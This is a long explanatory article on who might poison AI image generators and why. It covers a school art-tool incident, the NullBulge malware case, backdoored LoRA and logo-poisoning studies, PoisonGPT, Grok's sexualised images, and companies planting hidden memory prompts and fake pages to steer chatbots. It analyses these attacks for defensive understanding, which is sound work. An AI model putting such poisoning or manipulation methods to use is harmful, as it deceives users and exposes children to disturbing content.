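CalMatters published its article in February 2026, and other news sites reprinted it. The coverage began with one homework assignment and a few parents using their laptops. As far as anyone knows, nobody sabotaged the tool, though the coverage might have pleased a saboteur who wanted a scandal.

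### What changed in California's schools

The state education department published new guidance on AI a few weeks after the incident, mostly to meet an existing legal deadline rather than in response to the incident. *California SB 1288* (2024) had already required guidance by January 2026 and a model policy by July, and the department had been working on the guidance for months. State superintendent Tony Thurmond sent it to schools on 9 January in a letter titled *Release of California Artificial Intelligence in Education Guidance*. The model policy followed in June.

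Schools don't have to follow either document. The California Department of Education's *Model Policy* recommends that schools evaluate every AI tool before using it, considering educational value, ethical implications, data privacy, potential bias and equitable outcomes. A district could consider all five without trying any prompt that a child might use. The policy also recommends training staff to check AI-written or AI-drawn material before they give it to students, but that doesn't help when a student makes the picture at home.

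Los Angeles already had a stricter rule. Students had to be at least 13 and to have completed lessons on using technology responsibly before they could use approved AI tools, according to a district spokesperson in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026). That excluded fourth graders, who are usually nine or ten. Adobe told schools in a help article updated in October 2025, two months before the incident, that image generation was on by default for all students and that administrators could turn it off. Despite the district's rule, at least some young children's laptops apparently still offered AI.

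On 2 September 2026, the district revealed that it had blocked all students from using generative AI on district devices. Dale (2026), reporting for the Los Angeles news organisation LAist, wrote that this affected about 378,000 students. Senior administrators had made the decision without a vote, and some school board members learned of it at a public meeting. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that the administrators acted in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time.

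Schools Beyond Screens had campaigned for a ban, and the Pippi pictures may have helped its case. But neither Blume nor Dale mentions the pictures, and New York City announced restrictions at about the same time. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), New York's ban covers roughly 600,000 children up to eighth grade. One set of pictures probably doesn't explain a movement that large.

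### Can outsiders reach Adobe's training data?

Poisoning images on the web would be a poor way to attack Adobe's school software. The image generator in the school version runs on Firefly, Adobe's own family of models. Adobe says it trains Firefly on licensed pictures, such as those in its Adobe Stock library, and on pictures whose copyright has expired. It says it doesn't collect training data from the web. If that's true, buying all the lapsed domains in LAION-400M would have no effect on Firefly.

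But photographers and artists outside Adobe upload pictures to Adobe Stock for sale, and Adobe pays them when it uses their work for training. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that some of Firefly's training pictures had come from other companies' image generators. These made up about 5% of the total and had entered through Adobe Stock, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. The contributors weren't attacking anyone, but their uploads show that strangers can get pictures into the training data of a model that doesn't use the open web.

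Adobe told Bloomberg that it moderates every upload to keep out copyrighted material, trademarks, characters, logos and artists' names. Those checks mainly guard against legal trouble, so they might not catch a picture with a misleading description, although Adobe presumably looks for other problems too.

Even a picture that passed moderation would probably have very little effect, because Adobe Stock contains hundreds of millions of others. Rare terms would be easier targets, but those children care about are often character names, which Adobe says its moderators look for. The attacker would also need a contributor account, and Adobe would have a record of what that account uploaded.

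Licensing also has limited value as a safety measure, because it only gives Adobe permission to use a picture, and many pictures that are legal to sell are unsuitable for a nine-year-old. Adobe seems to recognise this. According to a comparison of its education plans, schools get about 360,000 "student-friendly" stock photos, while universities get more than 430 million. Part of that gap may be because the school version is free. But Adobe says the school generator runs on Firefly and doesn't mention a separate model trained only on the student-friendly photos.

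Firefly may not be the only model involved in future. Adobe (2025) says customers of its main Express product can also choose image models from Google, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and others. It's unclear whether school accounts include these. If they do, Adobe's promises about Firefly's training data wouldn't apply to those other models, and a school would be relying on several companies' security instead of only Adobe's.

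### Smaller apps and the people who run them

A small company that makes a colouring app probably can't afford to train its own image model. It might download an open-weight one and add a LoRA to give the pictures a cartoon style. In one study, poisoned LoRAs uploaded to Civitai and LibLib passed the sites' checks, so a developer couldn't rely on those checks to find a hidden attack.

Apps often add words to a user's prompt before sending it to the model, which could make a poisoned file behave in ways its maker didn't plan. In the experiment by Lyu, Xu and colleagues, the phrase "high-quality" triggered disturbing pictures. If a children's app added that phrase to every request, almost every child would be at risk, but the developer would probably notice within the first few minutes of testing. The poison would reach children only if the developer missed it, and someone who uploads a file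 for strangers to download can't know what words their apps will add.

Most people who download cartoon styles are presumably adults making pictures for themselves, so someone who specifically wanted to reach children might wait years for a children's app to use the file.

The people who run an app have much more direct control and don't need to poison anything. An employee could weaken a filter or change the instructions the software adds to prompts. Adobe's response shows how quickly staff can change what a school product gives to children. Staff at another company could make a harmful change just as quickly, although the company would normally have records of who made it.

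No one is publicly known to have tampered with a children's image generator to make it produce disturbing pictures. Nobody seems to have searched these apps for poisoning the way Carlini and colleagues searched image datasets, and many are too obscure for a bad picture to reach the news.

### Elsagate and advertising money

The best-known case of people putting disturbing material where children would find it is Elsagate. Internet users gave this name in 2017 to a large number of strange YouTube videos, some of which also appeared in the YouTube Kids app. The videos showed familiar characters, such as Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, Spider-Man and Peppa Pig, in violent, frightening or sexual situations. Their titles and thumbnails often looked like those of ordinary cartoons, so a child could move from a real episode to a disturbing imitation without noticing.

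Advertising income was an obvious motive. YouTube shared advertising revenue with channels, and small children will watch the same characters again and again. A cheap animation with a popular character in the title could earn money even if no adult would choose it. YouTube treated money as part of the problem. In June 2017 it said it would remove advertising from videos in which family entertainment characters behaved violently or offensively, and that November it announced that it had closed some channels and was enforcing its rules more strictly.

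But advertising doesn't fully explain the content, because harmless cartoons earned money too. Some makers may have copied whatever was already popular, including its nastier parts, without thinking much about who was watching. Others may have intended a joke for adults, and a few may have enjoyed the idea of upsetting children. The writer James Bridle, whose essay that November brought the videos to many people's attention, argued that it was impossible to tell how much of the material was automated. The many makers worked in different countries and probably didn't all have the same motive.

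Elsagate shows that some people will make disturbing videos for children when it pays, but someone who poisoned another company's image generator would earn nothing when a child received a horrible picture from Adobe. The Elsagate video makers earned more each time a child watched, and they could also see their view counts and make more of whatever worked.

The owner of a children's app could earn advertising money from the pictures, but would have little reason to make them disturbing, because a parent who sees a gory picture will probably delete the app, ending that income. The more likely equivalent of Elsagate is a careless developer who releases dozens of cheap drawing apps, uses whatever free model is available and never tests what it gives to children. Those apps could do a lot of harm even if nobody had poisoned the model.

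### Who else might target children

Someone with a sexual interest in children might want them to see sexual pictures, but a poisoned generator is a poor way to do it. It gives the attacker no contact with the child and usually no way to know who saw the picture.

A troll who wanted to horrify parents would have to get a poisoned model into a children's product, and then hope that a child told an adult and the adult told the press. In the Pippi case, the girl's father found out, other parents repeated the test and an organised group took up the complaint. Another child might close the window and say nothing, perhaps out of embarrassment or because they thought they were to blame.

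Opponents of AI in schools could benefit from a scandal, but they don't need to tamper with the software to get one. They can type in ordinary prompts and publish any bad results. The Welsh blogger wondered whether the Instagram account that shared the Pippi pictures had some "beef" with the school district. If it did, that would give it a reason to publicise the pictures, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had tampered with the software.

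A saboteur would have a better reason to choose a children's product, because people judge a company more harshly for showing something sexual to a child than to an adult. Even so, the effect on Adobe seems to have been limited. The company changed the software within a day of hearing about the pictures, and a year later it was still offering schools an image generator that was on by default.

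## Malware aimed at users of open image generators: NullBulge

People who run an open-weight image generator at home choose their own model, usually from files that strangers have posted online, whereas a school that uses Adobe's software relies on Adobe to choose. In 2024, a Californian named Ryan Mitchell Kramer, using the name NullBulge and claiming to defend artists, posted a fake AI art tool that gave him access to the computers of people who installed it, including a Disney employee.

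### Files from strangers

Many hobbyists customize an open-weight model with LoRAs, adding one for a style and another for a character. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 new LoRAs a month on Civitai alone, and say the most popular add-ons on sharing sites often get hundreds of thousands of downloads. People choose add-ons by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings.

The danger depends on the type of file. A LoRA contains only numbers, so a bad one can spoil someone's pictures but can't read their passwords. Some older model files could also contain program code that ran when the user opened them, so many people now prefer safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers.

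Extensions for the software that runs the model are riskier because they have to run code on the user's computer to work. Someone who installs one is trusting its author about as much as the author of any other software they download.

### A fake extension for ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a popular free program for making pictures with Stable Diffusion and other open models. Users connect boxes called nodes, which each do one step, and can install nodes that other people have written. One of these was ComfyUI_LLMVISION, which appeared to connect ComfyUI to language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

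vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) reports that a Reddit user called AppleBotzz had uploaded the extension, and that its code stole passwords saved in people's browsers. ComfyUI itself was safe.

Like many programs, the extension came with a list of other software it needed. According to the security company SentinelOne's account of the attacks, *NullBulge* (2024), this list included counterfeit versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's software, which collected usernames and passwords from Chrome and Firefox. The counterfeits also gathered information about the computer, its location and the owner's finances, and sent everything to the attacker through the chat service Discord.

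NullBulge put similar tools on Hugging Face, including one that was supposed to describe pictures. It also spread infected add-ons for BeamNG, a driving game. The add-ons let the attacker control a player's computer remotely and install ransomware, which locks the player's files until the player pays.

NullBulge said that AppleBotzz was an innocent developer whose accounts it had stolen. SentinelOne thought it more likely that NullBulge had controlled the AppleBotzz identity all along, partly because nobody had ever posted a harmless version of the extension there, but it didn't have enough evidence to be sure.

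### From a home computer to Disney's messages

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, Kramer admitted that in early 2024 he posted a program on GitHub and other sites that he said could create AI art. The prosecutors don't name the program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies it as the ComfyUI extension.

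A Disney employee downloaded the program to a personal computer in April or May. This gave Kramer access to an online account where the employee kept passwords for home and work. He used them to enter Slack, Disney's internal messaging service, and in May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. The data included messages, source code and information about unreleased projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist*.

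In July, Kramer contacted the employee by email and on Discord. He pretended to belong to a Russian activist group called NullBulge and threatened to publish what he had taken. The employee didn't reply, and on 12 July Kramer released the Disney files along with the employee's bank, medical and personal information.

SecurityWeek reports that Disney later dismissed the employee for misconduct and that he filed a complaint for wrongful termination. The company also reportedly decided to stop using Slack. The attack, which also invaded the employee's privacy, began with an image tool he had tried at home, so the attacker never needed to find a weakness in Disney's own systems.

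In May 2025, Kramer agreed to plead guilty to two federal offences: accessing a computer and obtaining information, and threatening to damage a protected computer. Each carried a maximum of five years in prison. A judge sentenced him to 15 months, according to MyNewsLA. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) gives the sentencing date as 15 May 2026.

### Did he care about artists?

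NullBulge presented the attacks as a protest. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* quotes its claim that "AI-generated artwork is detrimental to the creative industry and should be discouraged". *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, by the legal writer Yona, describes a message to the Wall Street Journal that said Disney was targeted for how it treated artists, AI and its customers. Another stated grievance was Disney's closure of the children's online game Club Penguin in 2017.

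SentinelOne concluded that NullBulge's main motive was money, not art, and that it had adopted a popular cause as cover. NullBulge had sold stolen login details on a criminal forum, along with stolen OpenAI keys, which let buyers use the company's models at someone else's expense. It had also spread ransomware.

The choice of victims supports this. Nightshade's users have a quarrel with AI developers, but most of the hobbyists who installed a ComfyUI extension had presumably never trained a large model, and BeamNG players may never have made an AI picture. NullBulge also sold access to OpenAI's models, which would be odd for an opponent of AI.

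But money doesn't fully explain Kramer's actions. When the threats failed, he gave away Disney's data, a release NullBulge had promoted with a public countdown. Yona mentions a belief that he wanted to raise his status among hackers, but doesn't say who holds it or why. The countdown is consistent with that motive, but it could equally have been meant to pressure his victims.

Kramer's guilty plea establishes that he stole the data, made the threats and pretended to belong to a group that the prosecutors call fake. Under federal law, threatening to damage a computer in this way is a crime only if the person intends to extort money or something else of value, so the plea suggests that he wanted something in return for his silence. In their summary, the prosecutors don't say what he asked for, mention the ransomware or the sales of stolen keys, or explain why he targeted people interested in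 AI art.

The man behind NullBulge may have both disliked AI art and wanted money. Even if his sympathy for artists was genuine, he acted on it by stealing from people who used image generators. He isn't known to have poisoned a model.

### Why he didn't change anyone's pictures

Kramer reached the people a troll would want to reach, and he had much more control over their computers than a poisoned model would have given him. A malicious extension could add words to every prompt or replace the finished picture with a disturbing one, without any model training. Yet the prosecutors and SentinelOne describe only theft, threats and ransomware.

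An obvious reason not to produce shocking pictures is that they would have alerted the victim. Someone who asked for a castle and got a mutilated body might wonder what they had installed. Kramer needed the extension to seem normal for long enough to find valuable passwords.

He also needed fewer victims than a troll would, since a troll can upset only the people he reaches. He admitted to breaking into the computers and accounts of the Disney employee and at least two other people, but one person with the right password was enough to get him 1.1 terabytes of Disney's data.

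Other criminals have used image generators as bait in similar ways. 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front* describes websites that promised to undress people in photos but infected visitors with password-stealing malware. Security researchers believe that Fin7, a Russian crime group, ran them. Researchers at Google Cloud found a separate campaign that used more than 30 fake AI websites, promoted through thousands of social media ads. The people behind such sites don't need a working image model or a poisoned one.

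### Offensive models, PoisonGPT and real deception

The trick people fear from trolls is a shared file that looks ordinary but produces shocking pictures the user didn't ask for. Many offensive models aren't tricks of this kind, because their makers advertise what they do. Civitai, for example, has hosted many models for making sexual pictures, and people download them for that purpose.

An example from outside image generation is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan's politics board and released in 2022. Before releasing it, he deceived the board's users by using the model to post there without telling them. But the people who downloaded the model knew it had been trained on 4chan posts.

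Openly sexual models can still produce unwanted nudity by accident. A hobbyist might merge one with a general-purpose model to get better skin and lighting, then share the result as a portrait model. Another user might then ask for a woman at a bus stop and get a nude image. That user would have good reason to complain, but the hobbyist may have meant no harm and just described the model carelessly.

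For PoisonGPT, a demonstration cited in the cat study, Mithril Security deliberately altered GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. In 2023, the company edited the model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, while it still answered other questions normally. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", so that a hurried user might mistake it for the original.

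A troll could use the same approach with an image model. PoisonGPT had a hidden fault and a deliberately misleading name, and it scored almost the same as the original model on a standard test. But Mithril Security revealed its own trick, to show why people need a way to verify where a model came from. The fault was a false statement about space travel, which would embarrass a careless user but not horrify them.

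NullBulge's attack also deceived users, but it hid malware that stole passwords. There is no equally well-known case of someone secretly making an image model or LoRA produce shocking pictures to upset the people who downloaded it. Such a case could easily go unnoticed if a few users complained under a file and the site deleted both the file and the comments. Chen and colleagues tested only files they had made themselves, so their study can't show how often this happens.

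### How well a poisoned add-on would work

The study does show that a skilled person could make a convincing one. Chen and colleagues made add-ons in which an ordinary word triggered content the user hadn't asked for. "Sportswear" produced clothes with a Nike logo, and "sexy" added a web address to the picture. When they ran these add-ons on Civitai, the hidden content appeared in 85% to 100% of the test pictures, depending on the add-on's style.

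The hidden content also survived merging, which is how hobbyists use such files. After the researchers merged a poisoned add-on with five harmless ones, one after another, the hidden content still appeared every time. People asked to choose between pictures from poisoned and original add-ons picked the poisoned ones 40% to 60% of the time, so a user would probably not notice a drop in quality.

Simpler attacks failed almost completely. The researchers tried seven other methods, including standard training with some poisoned examples, and gave each one 50 pictures, ten of them poisoned. The web address never appeared. The logo appeared in at most 7.4% of pictures, which doesn't show that any method worked, because the popular model DreamShaper drew a Nike logo for "sportswear" 13.8% of the time without an add-on. The methods did just as badly at producing sexual or bloody pictures.

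A troll who mislabels a few gory pictures, trains a LoRA on them and uploads it is unlikely to succeed. The attack that worked needed a training method the researchers designed, and they share the code only with people whose identity and purpose they can verify. With that method, making one of the logo or web-address add-ons took 17 to 25 minutes and less than nine gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have.

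In these tests, the sexual and bloody pictures still appeared only in response to a secret password. A troll could probably make ordinary words trigger them instead, as Lyu and colleagues did with their disturbing pictures.

The sharing sites would have trouble detecting such a file. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of poisoning in an add-on's weights. They gave it 100 add-ons, half of them poisoned with hidden content absent from its training data. The best version caught all 50 poisoned add-ons but also flagged 22 of the 50 harmless ones, so a site that used it to block uploads would soon lose its users.

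Another defence searches for words that make an add-on behave strangely. Examining one add-on took more than 24 hours on a powerful graphics card. In a test with the hidden web address, the search never found the real trigger, but it found three unrelated words that produced fragments of text in the picture. This method could help investigate a file that people have already complained about, but it's far too slow to check every upload. Civitai and LibLib acknowledged the researchers' warnings but gave no detailed plans to fix the problem.

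### What a troll would get out of it

The typical victim would be an adult alone at a computer, who can close the picture and delete the file. Users of open models also expect strange results. They often make a dozen pictures to get one they like, and discard those with extra fingers or melted faces. Some would find a grotesque picture funny, and others would blame their prompt or another add-on they had loaded.

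A suspicious user has an advantage over a customer of a commercial service, because they can run the same prompt from the same starting noise with and without the add-on. If the horrible picture repeatedly appears only with the add-on, they have good evidence that the add-on caused it. The test can't prove that anyone intended it, but the user can post both sets of pictures under the file as a warning.

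A troll might enjoy that warning. The sharing sites show download counts and comments, so someone who uploads a poisoned file can watch it spread and read the complaints, but the audience would be much smaller than Tay's.

The troll could get a bigger reaction by waiting. If the hidden trigger were rare, the add-on might become popular before anyone noticed, and the troll could then announce what was inside it. Thousands of people would check their files, and the site would have to explain how it had missed the problem. The site could delete the original immediately, but finding all the mixtures people had made from it would be much harder.

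To do this, the troll would have to make an add-on that thousands of people wanted. Chen and colleagues suggest copying a popular one that its creator charges for and giving the poisoned copy away, which saves most of the artistic work. The troll would still have to master a difficult training method and keep quiet for weeks or months, and another user might discover the trick first and get the attention for it.

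## How the cases compare: motive, access and cheaper alternatives

Three of the eight cases below produced disturbing output, and one of those three was a laboratory experiment.

| Case | Actor | Motive | Access | Method | Result | Disturbing output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat experiment | Researchers | Show the risk | Full control of fine-tuning | Memes captioned as cats | Model drew the memes for "a photo of a cat" | Yes, in the laboratory |
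| Expired domains | Researchers | Test the attack and look for real ones | Lapsed web domains | Replacing listed pictures | Found no real attack | No |
| Nightshade | Artists | Deter scraping | Their own pictures | Changes that people barely notice | Worked in tests; no confirmed effect on a commercial model | No |
| Poison Fountain | Anonymous opponents of AI | Damage AI | Public websites | Faulty code | No known effect | No |
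| Tay | Twitter users | Probably amusement | Public chat | Abusive messages | Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours | Yes, mostly text |
| ByteDance | An intern | Quarrel over computing power | Training systems | Stopping programs; colleagues allege more | Failed training runs, dismissal, lawsuit | No |
| School art tool | No known attacker | None known | School account | A homework prompt | Adobe changed the tool within 24 hours | Yes |
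| NullBulge | Ryan Kramer | Money, perhaps status | Victims' computers | Malware in a fake art tool | Stolen data, prison | No |

Outside the laboratory, the disturbing output came from people with very little access. The intern and Kramer had far more access, but neither is known to have used it to produce disturbing pictures.

The pattern could be a coincidence, because eight cases that each resemble the attack in some way aren't a representative sample. But it also has an ordinary explanation, which is that people who want to shock others usually have easier ways to do it, and those able to tamper with training usually have other goals.

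### When poisoning is worth the trouble

A simple rule makes this comparison more precise. For each thing an attacker could do, calculate:

chance of success × benefit − cost − expected punishment

Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how much the attacker would then lose. An attacker who follows the rule chooses poisoning only if it scores higher than every alternative, including doing nothing, which scores zero.

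Suppose a man wants to embarrass an image service that closed his account. He would pay $10,000 for a news story about the service producing vile pictures. He would pay $20,000 for a story about innocent customers receiving them, because that would make the company look worse. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option (invented figures) | Chance of success | Benefit | Cost | Expected punishment | Score |
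|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pictures on the web | 1% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$3,800 |
| Ask for offensive pictures and publish them | 20% | $10,000 | $100 | $50 | $1,850 |
| Fake a screenshot | 10% | $10,000 | $20 | $500 | $480 |
| Hack the service | 5% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | −$11,000 |

His best option is to ask the generator for offensive pictures and publish them. Poisoning is a worse option than doing nothing, and would be even if it were ten times as likely to work. Its chance of success would have to rise from 1% to just over 29% to beat asking. Making him angrier would change little. If he valued the scandal twice as much, a 1% chance of causing it would be worth only $200 more to him.

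An outsider needs a method that works, but for an employee who fine-tunes the service's model, the decision depends mostly on whether she thinks she'll get away with it. Suppose the work costs her $200 and she has a 50% chance of success, but also a 30% chance of being caught by the company, which would cost her $100,000. Her score is −$20,200, almost entirely because of the punishment. If she thought the chance of getting caught was below about 8%, poisoning would become her best option.

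### Asking, faking and hacking

Asking a public model for offensive pictures takes an afternoon at most. The person sees each result immediately and can publish the worst one the same day. The company can defend itself by saying that the user asked for the picture, but this may not help much if the picture is bad enough, because people also expect a company to refuse some requests.

Faking a screenshot is even easier. Someone can put any unpleasant picture next to a harmless prompt and claim that the service made it. The company may not be able to disprove this quickly, particularly if the person doesn't reveal which account they supposedly used. But other people will try the same prompt, and when they get ordinary pictures, the story may stop spreading. The Pippi pictures became a serious complaint partly because other parents got similar results.

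A journalist who typed the targeted prompt into a poisoned generator could get the disturbing picture too, and nobody could say the journalist had asked for it. Of the alternatives to poisoning, only hacking offers this advantage, so an attacker who needs lasting, repeatable proof has a reason to consider poisoning.

Ordinary hacking could produce the same effect faster. Someone who stole the right password might change what a service shows its customers or post pictures from the company's own account, and would know within minutes whether the attack had worked. But the law on breaking into computers is well established, as Kramer's prison sentence shows, whereas a prosecutor might struggle to explain to a jury why a misleading caption on a web page was a crime.

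### Millions of pictures from ordinary requests

The Grok scandal of early 2026 shows how much damage users' requests can do to a company without any poisoning. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly.

From late December 2025, users asked Grok to sexualise real photos of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The journalists conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million sexualised women.

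The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a broader definition that also covered men and children, and put the total at just over three million. It estimated that more than 23,000 of the images sexualised children, a rough figure extrapolated from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000.

Some users wanted other kinds of offensive material. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests and also found illegal Nazi and ISIS content. A hate group could therefore get propaganda from a well-known commercial model by asking for it, but would have to spread the pictures itself.

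Governments reacted within days. On 6 January, Fortune (2026) reported that Britain's top technology official had demanded urgent action from X and that the EU's executive had denounced Grok. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. AFP's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports that X announced a ban on undressing real people in images on 14 January, after California's attorney general had opened an investigation and some countries had blocked Grok.

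The trouble with Grok lasted all year. In October, the British regulator Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still sexualising pictures of people on request, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats a European Commission investigation as still unresolved in December. She points out that X had published three annual reports on its service's risks without mentioning Grok.

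Most of the users presumably wanted the pictures, or wanted to humiliate the women in them, and didn't think about X's reputation, though they damaged it about as much as a saboteur could have hoped to. The women and children in the photos suffered most.

One person with a nasty prompt could not cause a scandal like Grok's at every company. That scandal involved millions of pictures, real victims and an account that posted everything publicly. Vergnolle argues that the company had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. A service that refused most of these requests and showed its results privately would give a saboteur much less to publish.

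The outrage didn't drive everyone away, and a scandal can attract visitors even while it hurts a company's reputation. X's head of product said that a four-day surge in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

Asking also carries some risk. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* reports that X promised to deal with users who broke its rules and to notify law enforcement about people who sought sexual material involving children. A person who asks for illegal pictures from their own account leaves a record. Someone who wants to embarrass a service can avoid most of this risk by asking for a picture that is offensive but legal.

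### A logo that nobody notices

Some kinds of poisoning would have a more obvious commercial purpose. *Silent Branding Attack* describes a hypothetical company owner who wants a new logo to appear in other people's AI pictures. The attacker blends the logo into objects such as backpacks in a collection of attractive images, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the collection online. Someone else then downloads it to fine-tune a model.

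The method depends on repeating the same shape across many training pictures without mentioning it in any caption. The model can then learn to include the shape whatever the prompt says. The researchers first showed this by fine-tuning a model on pictures of a toy in various places. The toy then also appeared when they asked for a campfire.

They then tried eight invented logos. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 45% of the model's output for a general collection of images and in about 40% for a collection of tarot cards. When only a quarter of the pictures contained it, the rates fell to 10.5% and about 14%. People who inspected the altered pictures rarely noticed anything wrong.

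Targeting one subject took much less poison. The researchers put the logo only on backpacks, altering 5% of the collection, and it then appeared in 48.5% of the results. The logo also spread to new models trained on pictures from the poisoned ones, though it appeared less often. The rate fell from 51% to 43% in the best trial and from 18% to 7% in the worst.

The researchers warn that someone could hide hate symbols in the same way. They tested only logos, and an attacker would have a different motive for hiding those. Psychologists have found that people can come to like something they see repeatedly, even if they don't consciously recognise it, so a logo can benefit its owner for years without anyone noticing it. A disturbing picture works only if someone notices it, and once enough people do, the company will remove it.

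Poisoning may be a poor investment even for a company that wants to spread its logo. The company can't know who will download the poisoned collection, and if it's caught, it might have done better to buy an advertisement. *Silent Branding Attack* shows that the method can work in a laboratory, but there doesn't seem to be a known case of a real brand using it.

### Companies that manipulate chatbots for money

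Companies have manipulated chatbots' answers in plenty of known cases, mostly by changing what a chatbot finds on the web, which is quicker than changing what it learns.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this in February 2026. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

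The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the test in a post called *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but Germain didn't need to affect anyone's training. Chatbots sometimes search the web for details they lack, and he deliberately asked about something they would have to look up. This didn't change the model's weights, so the claim would probably have faded from the answers if he had deleted the page, whereas poison in a model remains until somebody retrains or replaces it.

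The trick doesn't always work. Another journalist tried to take Germain's title with her own page, but the chatbot she wanted to fool still named him as champion. Germain suggested in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his claim had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even while calling it false. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers got four AI search tools to cite an invented concept within a week but mostly failed with other topics. False information seems most likely to work where there is little true information to compete with it, much as rare words are the easiest to poison in training.

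Businesses have an obvious reason to try this. In June 2026, Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had tried to influence what AI tools recommended by spamming a forum about biohacking, the use of drugs and gadgets to improve one's own body.

Others target a chatbot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in 60 days. The companies hid them behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button also sent the visitor's chatbot an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers.

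In China, firms sell this as a service. For its annual consumer rights programme in March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "black hole-level battery life", and publish fake reviews of it. A popular chatbot was recommending it within hours, according to China Media Project (2026). Three-month subscriptions cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), and one provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year.

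The trade continued after it was exposed. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported in June that the trade had become better known and that some providers now describe their work as "managing sources". According to the article, a provider proves that it has done the job by asking the chatbot about the product before and after, and showing that only the later answer mentions the client. A seller of training-time poison couldn't offer that proof until the developer released a new model, and few clients would pay to wait for one.

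Nobody seems to know how big this market is. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* quotes an estimate of 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) for China in 2025, rising to $91.9 billion by 2030. Caixin Global (2026) quotes another research firm's forecast of only $7.3 billion by 2031. The two firms must be counting different things, and both totals probably include a lot of honest marketing.

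Caixin Global also reports that vendors charge listed companies roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter to help shape chatbots' answers to investors about the companies' earnings. Clients use the same tools to plant damaging information about competitors. So companies do pay to sabotage rivals through AI, but they do it by spreading false or harmful claims that chatbots then retrieve.

Google has extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on how difficult this is to enforce at the source. If enforcement improves, some of these firms might try to poison training data instead. They would still want to sell blood pressure monitors and accounting software, and disturbing images would put customers off.

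### Who is most likely to try it

The ranking below reflects how likely each suspect is to try training-time poisoning and succeed in showing disturbing pictures to at least some real users. It's a judgement based on motive, access and alternatives, since there are no documented cases to count.

**Trolls who share model files** are the most plausible culprits. Anyone can upload an add-on under a false name with little risk of punishment. But making a convincing add-on takes skill, and it would mostly reach hobbyists, so a small incident is much more likely than a large one.

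**Employees and suppliers with a grudge** come next. They have by far the best access, but they are few and easy to identify, and breaking a project is usually easier than poisoning it. They would rank first by the harm a successful attack would do, because a company's own model could reach millions of customers.

**Hate groups** have the motive that fits the method best, but most would have to use the same public sites as trolls. They can already make propaganda with open models and post it on social media, where it reaches the people they hate and the people they hope to recruit.

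**Activists** have better tools and more supporters than any hate group. They rank lower because disturbing pictures would hurt their cause.

**People who target children** would need a children's app to use their poisoned file, or a job at a company that makes such an app. The attack would earn them nothing, and someone who enjoys upsetting children could do it more directly by posting videos or messages where children will see them.

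**Rival companies** are the least likely to poison an image generator. They have the money to hire experts, but they have the most to lose, and they can already pay for unflattering chatbot answers about a competitor.

The order of the first two and of the last three is uncertain. Better screening on the sharing sites would move trolls down the list. A company that let outside contractors fine-tune its models without checking their work would give those contractors a better chance to poison them than the ranking assumes.

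### People who don't count the cost

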